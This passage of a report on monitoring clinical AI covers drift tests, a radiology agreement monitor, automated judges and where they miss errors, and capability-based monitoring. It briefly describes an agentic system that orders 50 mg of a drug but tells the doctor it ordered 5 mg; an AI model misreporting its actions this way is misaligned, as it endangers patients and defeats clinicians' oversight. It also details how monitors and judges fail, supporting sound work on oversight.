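- **Active labelling.** Clinicians label the cases likely to be most informative, such as those where the model is least certain, instead of a random sample. The error rate among those cases will exceed the overall rate, so the hospital needs a test designed for this kind of selection.
- **Surrogate labels.** The hospital uses something easier to obtain, such as a billing code (as Epic did for sepsis), a laboratory result or readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. Surrogates can be inaccurate and can themselves get worse over time.

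They also describe a test that uses both the patient's characteristics and whether each prediction was right. It can detect that errors are becoming concentrated in one group of patients even if average accuracy hasn't changed.

All these tests assume that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, which is doubtful if the same patients keep returning or an outbreak starts halfway through. The test for covariate shift also assumes that the relation between findings and outcomes has stayed the same, which a hospital usually can't verify without labels. The tests lose power when the data have many dimensions, as text and images do.

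*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* is a position paper that covers only predictive models and doesn't test its whole procedure in a hospital. Dolin and colleagues deliberately leave out language models, whose varying answers, hallucinations and changing prompts their framework does not yet handle. Part of the method could still be useful for language models. Software can turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a hospital could test whether this month's embeddings differ from last month's. A difference would show that people are asking for different things. To find out whether the answers got worse, someone would still have to define a correct answer and check for it.

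### Monitoring a radiology model without labels

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested a way to assess individual predictions without labels. They monitored a commercial, FDA-cleared product that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They could see the product's yes-or-no answers but not its weights or training data. They trained five other models to do the same job, using 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition. For each new scan, the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the product. If all five agree, the radiologist has more reason to trust the answer. If few or none agree, the radiologist should set the answer aside and read the scan in the usual way.

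They tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed bleeding.

| Agreement with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

The product was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one model disagreed, so the monitor was informative. But in 138 cases all five models agreed with a wrong answer. Judging by the study's counts, 117 of these were bleeds that the product and all five models missed. The 138 cases mostly involved very faint bleeds, or features such as calcification that look like bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

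They also estimated whether the warnings would improve accuracy enough to justify the extra reviews. They assumed that radiologists would correct every error among the flagged scans, and resampled the data to simulate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed. When the product reported a bleed, the warnings were clearly beneficial in all three settings. At 5%, accuracy improved by 38% in relative terms, with 0.14% unnecessary reviews. When the product reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were. At 30%, accuracy improved by 3.4% with 1.1% false alarms, but at 5% it improved by only 0.41% with 1.4% false alarms.

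Comparing those percentages directly treats an unnecessary second look as if it were as bad as a wrong answer. If the last two percentages refer to the same scans, they mean three or four extra reviews for each missed bleed found, which many hospitals might accept. No radiologist used the monitor with live patients in this study, so it doesn't show how often radiologists would correct an error or start ignoring the warnings.

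The monitor could also help detect drift. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement by day, week or month and investigating when it moves outside the expected range, though they did not test this. A fall could mean that the product has changed, the hospital has a new scanner or patients' scans have become harder to read. But a new scanner might also cause all six models to make the same errors, which would leave agreement unchanged.

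So far the evidence covers one yes-or-no question about one kind of scan. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) write that the findings probably generalise to other clinical applications. They also report that the monitor's performance differed between gender, age and racial groups.

The method does not carry over directly to free text. Six models can agree or disagree about whether a scan shows bleeding, but two correct discharge summaries may differ in wording, detail and order. Software would have to divide each summary into claims and then decide which ones match. The Stanford team also needed labelled scans to train its five models, and the benefit of adding more began to level off only after about 10,000. Repeating that for each of the hundreds of tasks that clinicians give a chatbot would be impractical. A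 hospital could compare several general-purpose models instead, but they may have learned from much of the same text and could make the same mistakes.

### How automated judges work and how well they agree with clinicians

For free text, the usual substitute for a clinician's review is an automated judge. Its prompt contains the output to be graded, a rubric (a written set of criteria), and often the source material. The criteria for a discharge summary might be that every drug in it appears in the chart at the same dose and that it leaves out no allergies. The judge returns a score or a verdict for each criterion, usually with a reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites research outside medicine in which rubrics written for a specific case worked better than general ones.

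Before relying on a judge, a hospital should compare it with clinicians on the same outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that had done this. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These percentages can make a judge look better than it is when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs contain a serious error, a judge that approves everything will agree with clinicians 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and would be zero for that judge.

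AI judges agree most closely with humans on tasks where the judge is given the correct answer. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to grade answers to questions about medical images, with the correct answer supplied each time. It agreed with a human on 96.5% of 200 free-form responses, with a kappa of 0.93. The human was one of the researchers and had no clinical expertise, and no clinician checked the labels. A hospital does not have correct answers to supply for its staff's everyday requests.

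Agreement can also be good without an answer key if the question is narrow. *WER is Unaware* (2025) tested a judge that rated whether speech recognition errors would have no impact, minimal impact or significant impact on the clinical meaning of a conversation. The judge matched the reference labels in 90% of 50 cases, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. The judge and the two clinicians all did worst on errors of minimal impact, and one clinician did much worse than the judge.

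In broader assessments, agreement depends on the kind of error. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with a physician on 650 blinded samples of medical text. Kappa was 0.76 for errors stated with confidence and 0.75 for invented entities, but only 0.44 for misread clinical clues and 0.42 for misapplied terms. The model did best on mistakes visible in the text and worst on those that require an understanding of the case. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

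A single figure for a judge's overall agreement with clinicians can hide the criteria on which they disagree. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes work by Williams and colleagues, who compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, because a judge may be reliable at assessing whether a summary is complete but not whether a treatment is appropriate.

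A judge's measured agreement with clinicians also depends on whose ratings it is compared with. In one study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. Low agreement may therefore reflect a poor judge, a vague rubric or a question on which doctors themselves disagree. Having two clinicians label the same cases first would show how much agreement the hospital can reasonably expect.

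### Errors that judges tend to miss

Omissions are one weak point of models used to judge reports. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) inserted errors into radiology reports and asked several models to count them. All the approaches found most of the false findings, but they undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. In a separate test with errors marked by experts, most combinations of model and prompt counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more than six. A hospital that used such a judge could see only a small rise in the error count after a large decline in quality.

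A judge also can't catch an error if the evidence is missing from its prompt. Suppose an agentic system orders 50 mg of a drug and then tells the doctor that it ordered 5 mg. The final answer looks fine, and the mistake shows only in the record system's response. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this by inserting eight types of clinical error into the recorded actions of systems that work in electronic health records, then comparing judges' verdicts on the correct and faulty versions. Judges needed the record system's responses to detect errors that the final answer didn't show, while the agent's own reasoning helped little. Specialised medical models weren't necessarily better judges. Rule-based checks were a useful complement, which makes sense because ordinary software can compare two doses without interpreting anything.

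Judges have more general biases too. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* lists preferences for longer answers and for the judge's own output, as well as sensitivity to the order of answers. It also cites a later study that found no preference for length, so these biases may depend on the model and the rubric. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend choosing a judge from a different model family than the system it grades. That should reduce self-preference, but models from different companies may still share an outdated guideline or a common misconception. Adding judges may not help much either, since Williams and colleagues found that combining them into a jury only slightly improved agreement with clinicians.

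### Correcting the share of outputs that a judge flags

Even a good judge can give a misleading estimate of how common serious errors are. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. If 1% of 10,000 outputs contain a serious error, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be expected to flag 80 of the 100 real errors and 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs. Counting all 575 flags as errors would put the error rate at 5.75% instead of 1%.

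| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No serious error | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.75% of outputs, nearly six times the true error rate, and only 80 of the 575 flags (about 14%) are correct. Most flags are false because sound outputs far outnumber bad ones.

If the hospital knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true rate:

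true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case that is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0075/0.75, which gives the correct 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity figure. If the hospital believed specificity was 96%, it would get 2.3%, and at 94.5% it would get 0.3%. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within half a percentage point takes around 7,300 sound outputs that clinicians have checked, so the hospital still needs a large human review even with the judge.

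Real deterioration can also be hard to see in the flagged rate. If serious errors double to 2%, the share of flagged outputs rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%. Detecting that reliably takes about 16,000 outputs in each period. Software can grade that many, but an equally small change in the judge's specificity would look the same. Updating the judge can cause such a change, which is a good reason to keep re-scoring the same clinician-labelled cases.

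Published validation data show that false flags are a practical problem. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a judge to decide whether generated text revealed a sensitive diagnosis, and a human checked 300 of its verdicts. The human and the judge agreed on 85%, with a kappa of 0.72. Of the judge's 51 positive verdicts, 19 were false. It missed none of the 32 real cases, but by the 3/*n* rule its miss rate could still be as high as about 9%. Fifteen of the 19 false positives came from text that mentioned only symptoms. A person then reviewed every positive verdict that rested on symptoms alone, which was far less work than reviewing everything.

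A judge that measures the error rate poorly can therefore still be a good way to find errors. In the example above, clinicians who read the 575 flagged outputs would find 80 serious errors, compared with about six if they read 575 outputs chosen at random. Having a person confirm every flag, as Duke does, would correct the 495 false flags but would not find the 20 errors that the judge passed.

### Google's three-method framework

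Google's framework of November 2026, by Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, combines automated grading with two other methods. It begins with "critical user journeys", which set out who the user is, what they want to achieve and the steps they take. For a clinician drafting a discharge summary, the main risk is inaccuracy, such as an invented or missing fact. For a member of the public checking symptoms, it is a failure to point out signs that need urgent care. Evaluators then assess accuracy, safety and usefulness with three methods:

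- **Closed-question benchmarks** have fixed answers, so they are cheap to run repeatedly. They lack the complexity of real requests, and a model may have seen the questions in training.
- **Automated judges** can grade free text and long conversations at scale. In some tests a simulated patient withholds details, so that the judge can assess whether the model asks for them. Experts have to validate the judge's verdicts.
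- **Expert review** is the closest to real clinical judgement but the slowest. It includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

The framework applies all three methods during foundation model development, product development and monitoring after release. During monitoring, the developer tracks drift and system stability, while the hospital checks whether the product is safe in its workflow. Findings from either should then influence the next round of tests.

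Dividing the work this way is sensible because each method detects some problems that the others miss. A fixed benchmark can reveal a vendor update on the day it happens, since the questions haven't changed, but only fresh cases can reveal problems with new kinds of request. The framework leaves clinicians and developers to set pass marks according to the risks of each application. It is a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that hospitals using it detect a decline sooner than others.

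Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also suggest triage in which several independent AI checks automatically clear low-risk outputs and send uncertain or high-risk ones to clinicians. The danger is that some cleared outputs, which nobody reads, will contain serious errors. If triage worked like the judge in the example above, it would clear 9,425 of 10,000 outputs, including 20 with serious errors. To learn about those errors, clinicians would also have to review a random sample of the cleared outputs, reading about 470 on average for each serious error they found.

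## Can monitoring follow a model's capabilities instead of each task?

Monitoring every task separately would take more clinician time than most hospitals have. To show that serious errors in one task are probably below 1%, clinicians would need 300 reviews that find no serious errors, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 121 medical tasks for language models, compiled with the help of 29 clinicians. Reviewing 300 outputs for each would take 6,050 hours, about a year's work for three full-time clinicians, and the hospital would have to repeat the reviews to find out whether anything had changed. Some tasks are also too infrequent to monitor this way. If staff use a saved prompt ten times a month, collecting 300 outputs takes two and a half years, and the model behind the prompt may have changed several times by then.

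Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring capabilities instead of individual tasks. A hospital would group the tasks that draw on the same capability and review their results together. They argue that this would save work and reveal weaknesses that several tasks share, which separate monitors can miss because each picks up only a few of the resulting errors. The hospital would monitor each language model separately, since models differ in their training data.

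### Ten capabilities and nine dimensions

Kellogg and colleagues sort ten capabilities into three families.

| Family | Capabilities | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Content transformation | Summarization, information extraction, classification, simplification, translation | Discharge notes, medical coding, sorting patients' messages, plain-language consent forms |
| Clinical knowledge | Clinical reasoning, information retrieval | Decision support, insurance appeals, literature searches |
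| Governance and meta-control | Factual and clinical alignment, safety and refusal guardrails, monitoring of language and tone | Fact-checking outputs, blocking unsafe requests, catching stigmatizing language |

The governance family covers functions that check or restrain other outputs. These include automated judges, so under this scheme a hospital has to monitor its judges as well as the models they grade.

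For each capability, the hospital chooses what to measure from a list of nine dimensions. The proposal marks which dimensions are a priority for each of eight capabilities, counting the governance family as one.

| Dimension | What the hospital would look at | Capabilities marked |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality and accuracy | Factual errors, faithfulness to the source | 8 |
| Reasoning | Whether the logic is clinically sound | 2 |
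| Style | Clarity, readability, tone | 4 |
| Sycophancy and refusal | Whether the model agrees too readily or answers when it should decline | 3 |
| Input robustness and drift | Stability when prompts or data quality change | 8 |
| Equity | Differences between groups of patients or specialties | 8 |
| End-user preference | Edits, acceptance, escalation | 7 |
| Toxicity | Stigmatizing or otherwise inappropriate language | 5 |
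| Process | Cost, computing time, delay | 8 |
| Total | | 53 |

Clinicians could not check all of this by hand, so the proposal has two tiers. Automated judges and simpler metrics screen outputs often and cheaply, and people review the cases that the software flags. People also recheck the judges periodically, because reviewers see only what the first tier flags.

The hospital also needs records that let it group uses of AI by capability. Kellogg and colleagues suggest extending MedLog, a protocol for logging each use of clinical AI, so that every entry names the capabilities involved. They want one central team to run the monitoring, since a department that sees only its own tasks can't spot a problem it shares with others. They concede that a central team will respond more slowly to a department's particular needs.

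### A fault spread over three tasks

Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital where a model leaves out information because its inputs are too long. Hospital summaries, visit notes and patient instructions each have too few omissions for any one task to stand out, and the increase becomes statistically significant only when staff group the reports under summarization. Staff then trace the cause and add a step that shortens the input for all three tasks. In a second imagined case, a rare word fragment repeated many times in one patient's notes triggers biased language. Simulations show the same thing could happen in the other summarization tasks, so the hospital filters the input to all of them.

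Both cases are hypothetical. Kellogg and colleagues did not generate or analyse any data, and no published case yet shows a hospital finding a fault this way that it would otherwise have missed. But the statistical part of the argument is easy to check.

When many outputs each have a small, independent chance of an error, the number of errors roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the hospital expects λ errors, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

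P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

Suppose clinicians review 400 outputs from each of three tasks and normally find four omissions per task, but this time they find eight in each. If nothing has changed, the chance of finding at least eight in a given task is 5.1%, and many hospitals would not investigate that result. Pooled, the three tasks have 24 omissions where the hospital expected 12, and the chance of finding at least 24 is only 0.15%.

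Pooling can also hide a fault. Suppose the omissions number ten, four and four, because something has gone wrong with the hospital summaries alone.

| | Hospital summaries | Visit notes | Patient instructions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected omissions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Found, shared fault | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Chance of at least that many | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 0.15% |
| Found, fault in one task | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
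| Chance of at least that many | 0.8% | 57% | 57% | 6.3% |

When the summaries are tested alone, the probability of such a result arising by chance is 0.8%, or about 2.4% after allowing for the three tasks tested. Pooling the tasks raises it to about 6% because the two unaffected tasks dilute the fault, and a hospital using the usual 5% limit would ignore the result.

These are single outcomes, so the hospital also needs to know how often each approach would work. An alarm set at 11 omissions in any one task would have a similar false-alarm rate to one set at 22 in the pooled count.

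| What happens to omissions | Chance of an alarm, three separate tests | Chance of an alarm, pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| They double in all three tasks | 46% | 69% |
| They double in one task only | 19% | 9% |

Pooling is clearly better for a shared fault and clearly worse for an isolated one. A hospital doesn't know in advance which kind of fault it will have, so it should run both tests. That requires no extra reviews, because both use the same 1,200 outputs.

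But it also saves no reviews. The hospital saves reviews only if it reads fewer outputs from each task and relies on the pooled result. If it cut the total from 1,200 outputs to 400 and adjusted the limits, the chance of detecting a doubling in one task with separate tests would fall from 19% to about 6%, and the chance of detecting a shared doubling with the pooled test would fall from 69% to 28%. Capability-based monitoring makes better use of a given sample when the tasks fail together, but it can't make a small sample as informative as a large one.

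The calculation also assumes that omissions occur independently, which is doubtful here. A patient's long chart may cause omissions in both the hospital summary and the discharge instructions. If every omission came in such a pair, the 24 omissions would be 12 independent events, compared with an expected six. The chance of 12 or more would be 2%, rather than 0.15%. Counting affected patients as well as affected outputs would help the hospital avoid treating related omissions as independent.

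### Is summarization one thing?

The capability names describe work as people see it. Nobody has shown that a model uses the same mechanism to summarize a ten-minute conversation and a month of hospital notes. The boundaries between capabilities also depend on who draws them. Kellogg and colleagues' preprint of November 2025 listed "decision support/question answering" and a single safety guardrail. The version published in May 2026 replaced these with clinical reasoning and three separate governance capabilities. Such changes are normal because Kellogg and colleagues call the taxonomy preliminary, but a hospital that had started grouping its records by the first version would have had to sort them again.

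Many tasks also use more than one capability. Insurance appeals appear under both summarization and clinical reasoning, and discharge instructions under both summarization and simplification. If an appeal letter leaves out a treatment that failed, the cause may be poor summarization of the chart or poor reasoning about why the treatment mattered. Staff have to decide where to count the error, and if they count it under both capabilities, one mistake can contribute to two alarms.

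Even the word "omission" can cover different problems. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases adapted from doctors' real requests for specialist advice. They used "omission" to mean failing to recommend something appropriate, such as a test. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, which is a good reason to monitor them. But leaving an allergy out of a summary is a different mistake, and a hospital that counted the two together could look for a common cause that doesn't exist.

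Test results also vary widely within a single capability. Kellogg and colleagues list medical coding as an example of information extraction. But when Bedi and colleagues tested nine models on 35 benchmarks, the models did best at extracting specified information from clinical notes, and assigning billing codes to notes was among their weakest tasks. Scoring may explain part of this gap, because language models graded the extractions, while a stricter formula compared the billing codes with an answer key. The gap also doesn't show whether the two tasks can be monitored together. That depends on whether they get worse at the same time, which they could do even if models make many more errors on one than on the other.

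### Does performance on one task predict performance on another?

Some of the strongest evidence that performance carries over between specialties comes from *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, covering 38 specialties. Models that did well in cardiology also did well in infectious disease, haematology and critical care, with correlations above 0.9. Correlations with pathology and radiation oncology were lower. The task was always to read a case and give advice, so the findings give some support to pooling results for one capability across the main medical specialties, and less to including the unusual ones.

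Performance carries over less well between different kinds of test. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on tasks with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations, and 12 of them on open-ended tasks that automated judges graded. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks and eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones. For the eight models that appear in both the published top 12 for checkable tasks and the open-ended results, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

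That figure needs some caution because all eight models are strong and close together, so small differences can easily reorder them. Including weak models would probably make the correlation positive. One of the judges was also GPT-5 mini, which may have favoured the two GPT models at the top of the open-ended ranking. Still, a hospital choosing among leading models could not have relied on multiple-choice results to find the one that would write the best answers.

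Bedi and colleagues found a similar difference between areas of work. Across nine models from 2024 and early 2025, average scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes and from 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. Newer models would presumably score higher. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, so the results can't show how consistent a model is within them.

A bigger problem is that all these comparisons show whether models that are better at one task are also better at another, while a monitoring team needs to know whether a model that gets worse at one task also gets worse at another. Pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry too, but a pupil who forgets a geometry theorem won't necessarily start making mistakes in algebra. The models in *LiveMedBench* ranged widely in ability, with GPT-5.2 scoring 39.2% and GPT-4o 5.1%, and a range that wide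 tends to produce high correlations between almost any two medical tests.

To find out whether monitoring can follow capabilities, researchers would have to change one model and see which tasks' results changed together. Warner and colleagues did something close to this when they tested compressed versions of Qwen3 30B-A3B. Compression stores a model's weights with less precision, which saves memory and makes the model faster, so a vendor or hospital could use it to save money. Storing the weights in 8 bits made little difference, but one 4-bit version did slightly worse on most of the datasets. Pooling results across tasks is a good way to find small, widespread declines like this one. But the decline affected most of the tests, whatever capability they measured, so a hospital might have found it sooner by pooling all the tasks together than by pooling them by capability.

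Benchmarks also differ from hospital work. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that they are necessary but can't predict performance in use, because they rest on unstated assumptions, such as that a substitute outcome resembles the real one. Wu and colleagues had physicians select changes to each test case that left the right advice unchanged, such as an extra detail of medical history, and every model did worse on the altered cases. Performance that drops between versions of the same case may also drop between tasks, so a hospital should be careful about assuming that a model that writes good visit notes will write good discharge instructions.

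Kellogg and colleagues also recommend checking related models when a weakness is found in one, because many developers train on similar text with similar methods. Yan and colleagues compared the 100 lowest-scoring cases of several leading models. The average overlap between two models was 0.24, which is the share of cases on either list that were on both. This means that about 39 of each model's 100 worst cases were also among the other's. Yan and colleagues call this overlap low and conclude that each model has its own gaps, but two random lists would share only about four cases. Some cases may be hard for every model or have flawed marking criteria. Checking related models looks sensible, though finding most of a model's worst failures would still require testing that model.

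### Does one repair work for every task?

The main practical benefit of finding a shared cause would be fixing errors in several tasks at once. Duke's instruction to copy medication doses word for word was this kind of fix, but no published figures show how much it reduced errors in each task.

Shared repairs usually help in tests, but by very different amounts. Yan and colleagues let six models look up medical references while answering cases from January 2026, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training. All six improved. Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%.

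Warner and colleagues found that telling OpenAI's gpt-oss models to reason for longer improved their results on every dataset except PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, and a test in which the right answer is "none of the above". But the versions of the Ministral models trained to reason did worse than the ordinary versions on almost all the datasets.

A repair that works in one product can also do harm in another. Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations. It improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical search tools worse, probably because those tools already had carefully written instructions. A hospital that found too many omissions and added the same prompt to every product could help some users and harm others. They tested different systems on the same task, so their results don't show how often a repair fails when one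 model does several tasks.

The repair in the imagined hospital has a similar risk, because shortening the input leaves out information and the three tasks depend on different parts of the chart. A patient's instructions need the latest medication changes, while a summary of the hospital stay may need a test result from the first day. A single rule for shortening charts could fix omissions in one task and cause new ones in another.

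Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that the same fix may not work for every task. They advise keeping example inputs from every workflow so staff can confirm that a fault is shared and that the repair works in each one. They also advise checking that the fault lies in the language model before assuming that other tasks share it. The failed evidence check in Duke's tool, for instance, was a fault in the surrounding software, and grouping errors by capability could have led staff to look for it in the model.

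### How many false alarms the scheme would produce

The 53 marked combinations of capability and dimension would each need at least one test. Kellogg and colleagues leave the frequency and thresholds to later research. Suppose a hospital runs each test weekly and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm each time:

53 × 52 × 0.01 = 27.6

It would raise about 28 false alarms a year for each model, even if nothing went wrong. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week would be 41%. Related measures will often move together, which would bunch the alarms into fewer weeks but leave the yearly average the same.

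The true number of tests would probably be higher than 53, because that count treats the three governance capabilities as one. Measuring equity also means comparing other results across groups of patients, so each equity mark could stand for a dozen comparisons. Monitoring every task would still be worse. Testing each of the 121 tasks on Bedi and colleagues' list once a week, on only one dimension, would produce about 63 false alarms a year at the same rate.

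The hospital could raise its alarm limits to have only one false alarm a year across all 53 tests, which would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% for each test. For the pooled count of omissions, the limit would rise from 22 to 26. The 24 omissions in the example would then not trigger an alarm, and the chance of detecting a doubling in all three tasks would drop from 69% to 37%.

Weekly testing on this scale also depends on software. Clinicians would need 200 hours to read the 1,200 outputs in the example, so they could not do it every week for even one measure. If automated judges screen the outputs, a change in a judge could raise alarms across several capabilities at once, which would look much like a shared fault in the model.

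### Which uses would keep their own monitor

Kellogg and colleagues expect monitoring by task to continue for a minority of very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a person checking the recommendation. Each hospital would decide where to set the risk threshold. The pooling calculation suggests that tasks with different inputs or users from the rest should also keep separate checks, because their faults are less likely to be shared. A hospital would still need to evaluate each new use before launching it and adding it to a group.

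The system would be expensive to build and run because it needs computing power, specialist staff and clinicians to label cases. Kellogg and colleagues say this may be too much for institutions with few resources, but they hope that shared monitoring between institutions will eventually reduce the cost. For now, they suggest a "lite" version for smaller organisations that uses simple sampling and manual review to monitor basic safety guardrails and summarization. This suits a hospital that mainly uses a model to write notes, but a clinic that mostly uses one to translate instructions for patients would do better to sample translations first, since the lite version doesn't cover them.

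## Do more capable models need less monitoring or more?

"More capable" can mean that a model makes fewer errors on the same tasks, can do more tasks, or can take more steps without a person. Fewer errors can justify checking a smaller share of outputs, but if people use the model much more, the number of serious errors can still rise, and each one is harder to find. Hospitals also have to monitor new tasks, because earlier tests didn't cover them. When a model takes more steps without a person, it needs checks along the way, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

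### The case for checking accurate models less

Scores on medical tests are still rising. HealthBench Professional scores models' answers to clinicians' requests against written criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores of 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, adjusted so that long answers don't earn extra credit. OpenAI has also reported improvements in real use, where its monitors flagged 71% fewer health answers for possible factual problems after two months, according to Search Engine Journal. A panel of physicians also rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. OpenAI produced all these figures about its own models.

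Academic studies also offer some support for lighter monitoring. In their NOHARM test of requests for specialist advice, Wu and colleagues estimated that following a system's advice exactly could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than leaving the request unanswered. This comparison matters most where patients wait months for a specialist.

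Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Physicians scored higher with AI than with conventional references, but still below the leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, likewise found that AI improved clinicians' diagnoses, but clinicians and AI together did not clearly beat AI alone.

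These results suggest that a clinician's changes can make a good answer worse. Checking also takes time away from patients. If 1 output in 1,000 contains a serious error, a clinician who spends ten minutes on each randomly chosen output will find one error about every 167 hours. At 1 in 10,000, finding one takes about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. Hospitals don't check a blood analyser by repeating every test by hand. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues compare the monitoring of AI with routine quality control for imaging equipment. If a model is reliably more accurate than the people checking it, occasional quality control looks more sensible than reading every output.

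### Do higher scores mean fewer serious errors?

The argument for lighter monitoring depends on more capable models making fewer serious errors, but average scores can rise even when serious errors don't fall. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) gives models a summary of what a patient has told a family doctor and tests whether they flag a dangerous condition when there is good reason to suspect one. A model scores 0 if it flags the same condition for every patient and 100 if its answers are perfect.

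| Model | Overall score | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, missed about half of the serious cases, so the stronger models are much safer on this task. But the two newest models improved on GPT-5.2 mainly by raising fewer false alarms. All three missed about 2% of serious cases, or 12 to 14 of the 640 in the test. With so few misses, the test could easily fail to detect a real improvement. The patients are also synthetic, and Cortico, which sells clinical software, validated its rules against reference judgements written by AI models, including some of those ranked.

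The kind of question also affects how accurate a model looks. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on dermatology. The model got 92.7% of multiple-choice questions right, but only 77.1% of open-ended questions based on case reports published after its training. The two formats aren't directly comparable, though the questions doctors face at work are more like the open-ended ones. When the model could search guidelines, textbooks and case reports, its accuracy on the open-ended questions rose to 80.5%. Both open-ended figures cover only the 44% of questions for which the search found enough evidence, so accuracy on the rest could differ.

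### Why rarer errors can mean more work

Suppose a hospital replaces a model that makes a serious error in 1 output in 1,000 with one that does so in 1 in 10,000. Staff trust the new model more and use it for more of their work, so the number of outputs grows from 100,000 to 2 million a year. The expected number of serious errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of outputs:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

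2,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200

Serious errors double when use grows twentyfold and the error rate falls only tenfold. Growth on this scale is hypothetical for a hospital, but consumer products already handle far more questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If each person asked one question and 1 answer in 10,000 contained a serious error, there would be over 23,000 serious errors a week.

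The new model may still be a good choice despite the higher total of serious errors. Each output is ten times safer, and if staff used to do the extra work themselves and made a serious error in 1 case in 500, the model has prevented thousands of errors. But its greater accuracy alone doesn't justify cutting the hospital's monitoring budget. Although the hospital can check a smaller share of outputs, it now has twice as many serious errors to find.

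Finding them also takes more work. Suppose the hospital uses the automated judge from the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a year | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Serious errors | 100 | 200 |
| Serious errors flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 4,995 | 99,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Hours to read every flag, at ten minutes each | 846 | 16,692 |

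Clinicians read about 63 flagged outputs for each serious error they find with the old model, and about 626 with the new one. Reading every flag from the new model would occupy roughly eight full-time clinicians, so a hospital would probably read only some and miss most of the errors.

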